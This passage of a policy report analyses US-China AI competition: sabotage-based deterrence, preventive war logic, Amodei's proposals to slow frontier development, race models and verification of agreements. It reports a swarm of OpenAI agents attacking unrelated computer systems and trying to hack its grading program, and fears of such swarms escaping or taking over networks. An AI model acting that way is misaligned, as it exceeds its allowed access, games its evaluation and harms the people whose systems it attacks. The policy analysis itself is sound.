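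"Preventive" would be more accurate than "preemptive", since a preemptive attack is meant to stop an imminent one. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, though they concede that most people don't yet see it that way.

MAIM is one part of a three-part strategy that also includes competition and nonproliferation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* summarises the other two parts for general readers. The United States would track AI chips as carefully as it tracks uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter. It would also make more chips at home to depend less on Taiwan.

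These parts can conflict. Stricter export controls would probably widen the American lead, and a wide lead would give China a reason to attack. MAIM is compatible with keeping chips away from terrorists and staying competitive, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI Action Plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

### Why a declining state might attack

James Fearon explained in 1995 why two rational governments might fight even though both would be better off with a deal. One reason is that a state growing stronger cannot commit to keeping a bargain once it is strong enough to break it.

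Suppose two countries dispute something worth $10 billion a year for the next ten years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning the whole $100 billion, and the war costs each $10 billion, so fighting is worth $40 billion to each. But one country's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent next year. A war over the remaining $90 billion would then bring that country an expected $9 billion and cost it $10 billion, so it would have to accept almost any terms.

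The stronger country can hand over the first year's $10 billion and promise to be generous later, but nothing will make it keep the promise. The weaker country attacks because it can count on only $10 billion from a deal and expects $40 billion from fighting now.

If the weaker country's chance of winning will fall only to 45 per cent next year, a war then would still be worth $30.5 billion to it, and the stronger country would have to offer at least that much to avoid one. Adding the first year's $10 billion, peace could bring the weaker country $40.5 billion, slightly more than going to war now. Even a fall from 50 to 10 per cent need not cause a war if it happens over eight years at five points a year. A large shift in power makes an attack tempting when it happens too fast for the two sides to adjust their bargain.

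AI could produce such a shift if it automated its own development. A commenter defending MAIM under *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) pointed out that a short gap in time becomes a large gap in ability when progress speeds up. If progress were ten times faster, a country six months behind would be missing advances that would take five years at today's rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive."

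Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win, including a guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs. A declining state has reason to doubt such a promise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could make it binding, for instance by building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and stops anyone from building a replacement that would. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. A better reason for China to feel safe might be that even a dominant United States would lose more than it gained by crushing China.

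Sabotage also costs much less than war. In the example, suppose the weaker country could spend $2 billion on sabotage to stop its decline and keep half of the disputed income. It would gain $48 billion, so it would be tempted to act even in the case of the slow decline, provided the victim did not respond with war.

The theory predicts more attacks than have happened. American officials considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and rejected it. In 1963 and 1964 they considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb, and again decided against it. Japan did attack in 1941, when its leaders believed their position could only get worse, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way.

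### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have sabotaged or bombed several nuclear programmes, and the record gives some idea of what an attack on an AI project might gain.

| Attack | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that had not begun operating | Disputed; Iraq switched to another method |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Syria never rebuilt it |
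| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates range from almost none to two years |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and related buildings | Early estimates ranged from months to two years |

Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, and Iraq never replaced it. But the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a larger and more secret one, which tried to enrich uranium instead. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors began dismantling the programme. The attack may therefore have sped up Iraq's work on enrichment, even though it closed off the reactor as a route to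 a bomb.

Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, says Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced them within months. American officials estimated that the operation had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years, but the researcher Ivanka Barzashka later argued that it had caused little or no delay.

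The destruction of the Syrian reactor looks more successful, though Syria was poor, had foreign help, and was soon fighting a civil war. Iran had more people who knew how to rebuild. After American and Israeli forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay to its nuclear program at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

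A short delay could matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so an attack that set American laboratories back a year could put China ahead. For the same reason, the United States would be strongly tempted to sabotage Chinese laboratories in return. It also has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, which none of the countries in the table had.

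### Unclear thresholds and hidden progress

No event in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that none seems worth fighting over. The proposed threshold, research done by AI alone, has this problem too. AI already does part of the research at American laboratories. If its share keeps rising, people will still do some of the work until the last stage, and a foreign government may not know when they have stopped.

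Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never said precisely how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid. This is a fair point about gross provocations, but it is less reassuring about AI development, because companies have commercial reasons to keep advancing AI in small steps and no such reasons to do slight damage to a foreign power grid.

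Even a clear threshold would be of little use if rivals could not see a country crossing it. MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and that they can make a model much more capable after its initial training. Spies would have to interpret the same uncertain evidence from a distance. American analysts badly misjudged the Soviet atomic programme, even though they were looking for uranium and factories, which are easier to recognise than improved software.

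Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs good information to make a credible threat, and inspections would provide it only after the threat had worked. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage can provide enough information at first, since security at most laboratories is poor. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI fears it could move too fast for anyone to react. If it took only weeks, a government would have to rely on existing plans and would have little chance to check whether a report was mistaken.

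### Whether sabotage could stop a project

AI development is fairly easy to disrupt as long as it depends on a few enormous data centres. Companies could make disruption harder by spreading a training run across many sites or building underground. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that this is already a serious problem for MAIM, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

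Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting everything would take so much money and time that a country trying it would fall behind. That would itself slow a bid for dominance. But a government with enough time to prepare could escape the threat, so MAIM might stop working after some years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile attacks, and the situation would become much less stable.

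Sabotage may also be too weak a punishment. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in March 2025 that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up. If success is worth 100, an attempt takes resources worth 5, and sabotage defeats nine attempts in ten, the average return is 10. That is twice the resources used, so trying still makes sense. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the attempt by itself, and no attack in the historical record suggests that it is that reliable.

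Threatening to attack other targets could make a country less willing to seek AI dominance. MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on such threats, which would make it far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter, because a country that keeps resisting inspections and hardening its data centres reveals its intentions. However, its leaders might be hardening the data centres because another country had threatened to attack them.

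In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's David Abecassis reports that players in tabletop exercises often have the United States and China secretly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects down. He had not seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development. Games only reflect what their players and designers believe, but this result fits what happened in Iran. *Against racing to AGI* also expects deterrence to slow AI rather than halt it permanently. It considers this worthwhile because each side would be slowing the other down instead of speeding up.

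### Attribution and escalation

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. This is true of the general threat, but not of the ladder of escalating attacks, which is meant to send a message. If American engineers can't tell whether a training run failed because of a Chinese attack or an ordinary fault, they learn nothing about what China will tolerate. If they blame China for an ordinary fault, the United States might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

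Open attacks would send a clearer message but carry a greater risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. In that case the United States would have little reason to fear sabotage, and MAIM would fail to restrain it.

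Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller thought the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence by making a first strike the normal response to danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for risks that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right that the incentive to attack would exist without their proposal. But the policy would add to the pressure, because a government that announces it will attack over an ambiguous threshold must follow through or lose credibility.

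Delaney reviewed the debate in December 2025 and estimated how likely MAIM was to work. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he saw a 60 per cent chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works roughly as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. The numbers are one person's judgement, but anyone who thinks MAIM is fairly likely to work should also think a dangerous confrontation is fairly likely.

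American analysts have begun to consider attacks by the United States. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how human-level AI would affect competition with China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He wants the government to study diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes on data centres in case China is about to develop such AI first. He acknowledges that strikes could start a general war, and he asks officials to study them without recommending them. Journalists covered the report, including Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

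Data centres have already become military targets for other reasons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller instead asks how a country could persuade its rivals not to attack its AI projects, and he describes three approaches.

A country can protect itself so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It can hide or harden its data centres and keep spare capacity elsewhere, including in allied countries. These measures threaten nobody, but they are expensive and slow development, and a rival can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also works badly against attacks that take very few resources, because an attacker with little to lose may try even if the odds are poor.

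Threatening retaliation requires less preparation, because the United States and China already have forces that could punish a large attack on their data centres. But small, deniable attacks seem unlikely to justify a war. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI projects may not deter an attack either, because a country that is losing the race would willingly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy a stronger one.

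The third approach is reassurance, which makes the future without an attack look more acceptable. The United States could share some technology, open parts of its AI development to inspection, or even deliberately leave its data centres exposed so that China could be sure of being able to stop it later. Mueller doubts that this last measure would be easy, because there are so many data centres and most belong to private companies. Suspicious foreign governments also tend to notice evidence that confirms their suspicions.

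A country cannot both fully protect its data centres and leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. MAIM's supporters prefer vulnerability, while most of their critics at RAND prefer protection. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that both disperse and defend their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Protection seems safer because it does not require a rival to judge correctly when to attack, but it does nothing to stop a country from building dangerous AI.

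### What leaders believe about AI

If Fearon is right that AI cannot defeat a large nuclear arsenal, China could lose the race and still be safe from conquest. But its leaders might attack if they believed that losing would leave China open to conquest. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AI when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government has limited control over such claims, because companies make bold predictions to attract investors.

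Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings present an awkward choice, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

China will not threaten to sabotage American AI unless it thinks American AI could overpower it. MAIM therefore depends on leaders holding a belief that Mueller wants to avoid encouraging, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about superintelligence among the steps that supporters of MAIM might take. According to Mazarr, most reports so far suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. That view makes an attack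 less likely for now, but it also means that the United States could come close to dominance before China tried to stop it, which would leave Chinese leaders less time to negotiate.

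## Proposals to slow AI development while ahead, and talks with China

A country that is ahead in AI could use some of its lead to slow down and make its models safer. The danger is that its own technology might escape its developers' control or help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Accidents with American AI fall outside this report's definition of security, which covers attack and coercion by others, but the worst of them could kill as many people as a war. Being stronger than China would not prevent such accidents, but having more time to work on safety might.

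### Six months of a two-year lead

In a 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the United States were two years ahead of China in AI, it might spend six months of that time making sure its own AI was safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. He accepted the usual objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and his answer was a larger American lead.

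A country can widen its lead in AI by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but only slowing its rival clearly gives it more time for safety work. If American companies work faster, reach a dangerous level of AI six months early and then spend six months on safety, they finish that work on the date they would otherwise have reached that level. Export controls avoid this problem if they work, which is one reason Amodei favours them.

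His two-year lead was hypothetical, and it is more than three times the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. If American companies used the same share of a seven-month lead, a quarter, they would have about 53 days.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that it was time to slow AI development. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels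 of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second needs government help, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies can agree on.

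*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had said yes by that evening. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

On 30 November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

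1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models and can block both their release and further training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
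5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the fourth part, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Researchers may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said this had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

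None of these proposals would pause AI development. Amodei calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

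### The objections of Sacks and Karpf

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still his adviser, told the AI companies in September that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted them restrained by product liability rather than government approval. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get regulation that suits them.

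Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harm, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more. Victims can also sue only after the harm is done. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

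The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. The plan would spare small companies that are far from the frontier, so it would not protect big firms in the usual way, by burdening small ones with paperwork. But a limit on the pace of development favours whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection is to who sets the pace, so a law that gave the decision to a public agency would partly meet it.

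### What a waiting period costs

If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days while Chinese companies advanced at their usual speed, two waits would cut a seven-month American lead (about 213 days) to about one month. A third would put China about two months ahead. The table shows how many waits leads of different lengths would cover under these assumptions.

| American lead | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
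|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven months | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| One year | 26 | 6 | 4 |
| Two years | 52 | 12 | 8 |

With a three-month lead, a single 90-day wait leaves the United States one day ahead. If Chinese companies wait as long and as often as American ones, the lead doesn't shrink. If they wait 60 days for every 90 that the Americans wait, a seven-month lead is long enough for seven 90-day waits.

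The table probably overstates how much each wait delays research, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20 per cent faster. During a 60-day wait, researchers would fall behind by 12 days' worth of work at the old speed. They could do that work in 10 days with the new model, so the wait would delay them by 10 days rather than 60. If the new model tripled their speed, the delay would be 40 days.

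*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in a detailed model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, requiring a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. A seven-month lead is longer than either delay, but a three-month lead is longer than only the 37-day one.

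But 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If China does not slow down, each day that the United States delays dangerous AI shortens its lead by a day, so a seven-month lead allows a total delay of at most seven months. To delay dangerous AI by two years and stay ahead, the United States would need China to slow down too, or would have to start with a much longer lead. Amodei is pursuing both, since he also supports three bills in Congress that would tighten export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

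Two other assumptions could change the result. Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so slower American progress would give them less to copy, and the lead might shrink more slowly than the table implies. The result also depends on whether every American company waits. Anthropic's six-week delay equals a fifth of a seven-month lead, but if OpenAI carries on, the delay weakens Anthropic's position and has little effect on the American lead or on when dangerous AI arrives.

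Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and built the model that Gould and Bostock used. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants the United States to pause immediately, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, but go only as fast as it must to stay ahead. His case depends on how long the safety research will take, which nobody knows. Amodei seems to think a year or two would help a great deal.

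### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed the conflict between speed and caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

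A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a caution of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.5, or 0.3, so it cuts its caution and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, for a payoff of slightly less than 0.2. It can get 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake. The most caution the leader can choose without being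 overtaken is therefore 0.4. In general, it is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Closer competition makes the leader less careful because the follower can overtake by giving up less caution. Greater enmity has the same effect because the follower will accept more danger to avoid losing. This supports Amodei's 2025 statement that a lead gives its holder room for safety. But export controls meant to create that room could also increase enmity. If they double both the lead and the enmity, as in the first and last rows, the danger does not change.

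Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding more teams to their model of an AI race can increase the danger. To their surprise, the danger also tends to rise when teams know more about their own capabilities and each other's. This may be a reason for caution about outside evaluations, since companies could learn from the reports how close their rivals are. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real companies and governments need this kind of information to make one.

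The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the danger than for estimating how large the danger is. It assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and that all teams consider a disaster equally bad. A government that does not believe AI could escape its control will fear only losing, and will take fewer precautions even with a comfortable lead.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

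Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner impose its will on every other country, rivals have a motive to attack before anyone gets it, and developers have a motive to skip safety work and so risk losing control of it. The winning government would also have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

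They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if it were sure the other would hold back too. Suppose a government values restraint by both countries at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between the two at 4, and holding back while the other races at 0. Racing alone is worth less than joint restraint because even a country with no competitor might lose control of its AI. With these values, the government should hold back if it thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

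If racing alone were worth 12, racing would always be the better choice, however much the government trusted its rival. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and Americans who think AI is easy to control will believe their country is in one. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how hard AI will be to control. The choice also depends on the value of coming second. If a country that held back while its rival raced still had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself, so that this outcome was worth 2 instead of 0, a one-half chance that the rival would hold back too would be enough to justify holding back.

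*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that winning the race may bring less than advocates of racing suppose, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. Katzke and Futerman start from the opposite assumption, that the winner would gain total dominance. Taken together, the two papers suggest that the race is extremely dangerous if AI brings dominance and less worth winning if it doesn't. Someone who wants to race could still answer that a modest advantage is worth pursuing if the danger is also modest.

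In October 2026 the same two philosophers joined Matthew Rendall to write *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They warn that the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because the winner of a nuclear arms race still controlled its bombs.

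They also don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, but they warn that an American sprint could change that. They explain why an AI race could be harder to manage than the missile race. Spies and satellites can count missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger. A country also might not know that hackers had disabled some of its defences. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

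### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes the opposite argument in *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter of the 2025 volume that also contains Fearon's. She thinks faster development could make the world more stable by shortening the period she considers most dangerous, when no government knows who is ahead or what the technology can do. More capable AI might also give leaders better information about their rivals and so prevent some wars that begin by mistake.

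Kreps agrees with Rendall's group that uncertainty is dangerous, but they disagree about whether moving faster would end it or make it worse. Kreps's argument works best if AI reaches a plateau where everyone can see the balance of power. It may not, because AI that can do research might keep improving itself. A faster race would also shift power more suddenly, giving the weaker side more reason to attack early.

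Most American opposition to slowing down rests on the fear that China would take the lead. Rendall and his co-authors quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the United States stopped for a year and China did not, a seven-month American lead would become a Chinese lead of about five months. China would then have the advantage in hacking and might be harder to defeat in a war over Taiwan.

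Those are serious harms, but they are much less severe than conquest. A Chinese lead of five months would be far too short for China to overcome the American nuclear deterrent. The fear of permanent domination is reasonable only if a short lead would become permanent, and the evidence for that is weak. The fear would be more reasonable during a pause of several years, which is why even Lifland would have the United States resume development if China refused to join.

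### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical about cooperation with China. As he understood it, American delegations had found little Chinese interest in AI safety. He thought treaties might make things 10 per cent safer, and that this was worth having. He thought a real pause would need compelling evidence of a danger to both countries.

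The two governments have since begun to talk. The White House published a fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Amodei describes the fact sheet as establishing a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraging further cooperation. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), also reported that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI. The fact sheet is a written American account, which is weaker than a text both governments have signed.

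Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and most of what is known about their discussion of AI comes from each side's account. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

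Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. Bessent's version would go further. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that one approved the software months earlier. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to either meaning.

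None of these commitments limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but the hotline could still prevent a war. If a swarm like OpenAI's escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. The hotline would let Washington explain quickly, though that would help only if Beijing believed the explanation.

### How either side could check

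The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why some technologies are much harder to control by agreement than others. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning secrets that could help their own country in a war. Whether they can do both depends on how easily they can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

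A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, so inspectors have to look closely. Such plants are few and separate from other industries, though, so a government can let inspectors in without revealing much else. An AI model can also be used for civilian or military work, such as repairing a bank's software or looking for weaknesses in an enemy's. But companies and armed forces increasingly use the same models and data centres, so an inspector who saw enough to rule out forbidden work might also see commercial secrets and military plans.

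Limiting all frontier training, whatever its purpose, would avoid the first difficulty, because inspectors would not have to distinguish civilian from military work. But both countries would also give up the civilian benefits. A waiting period is harder to check, because customers are allowed to use the new model while researchers are not, and the two uses look the same from outside the company. Evaluators working inside could probably tell them apart. But China is unlikely to give Americans an employee's access to its laboratories, and Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of copying its models, would probably not welcome Chinese evaluators.

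In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, and many co-authors argued that outsiders need ways to check developers' safety promises, including independent audits and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. Brundage later founded an institute for AI verification, whose *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that companies already permit. The highest is meant to be reliable enough to support a treaty, even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. No company is close to that level yet. Domestic audits would still help with an international agreement, because auditors could develop and test their methods before two hostile governments had to depend on them.

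Chips are easier to check than software. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos for SALT, and they can also find large data centres, but photographs do not show what the chips inside are doing. Because of smuggling, nobody outside China knows how many Nvidia chips have reached the country.

Any limit based on chips would also need regular tightening. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold each year. If the number of chips needed falls at the same rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take 25,000 in a year and about 6,000 in two. A data centre with 100,000 chips uses about 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, while one with 6,000 uses about 9 megawatts and is small enough for a government to hide in an ordinary factory.
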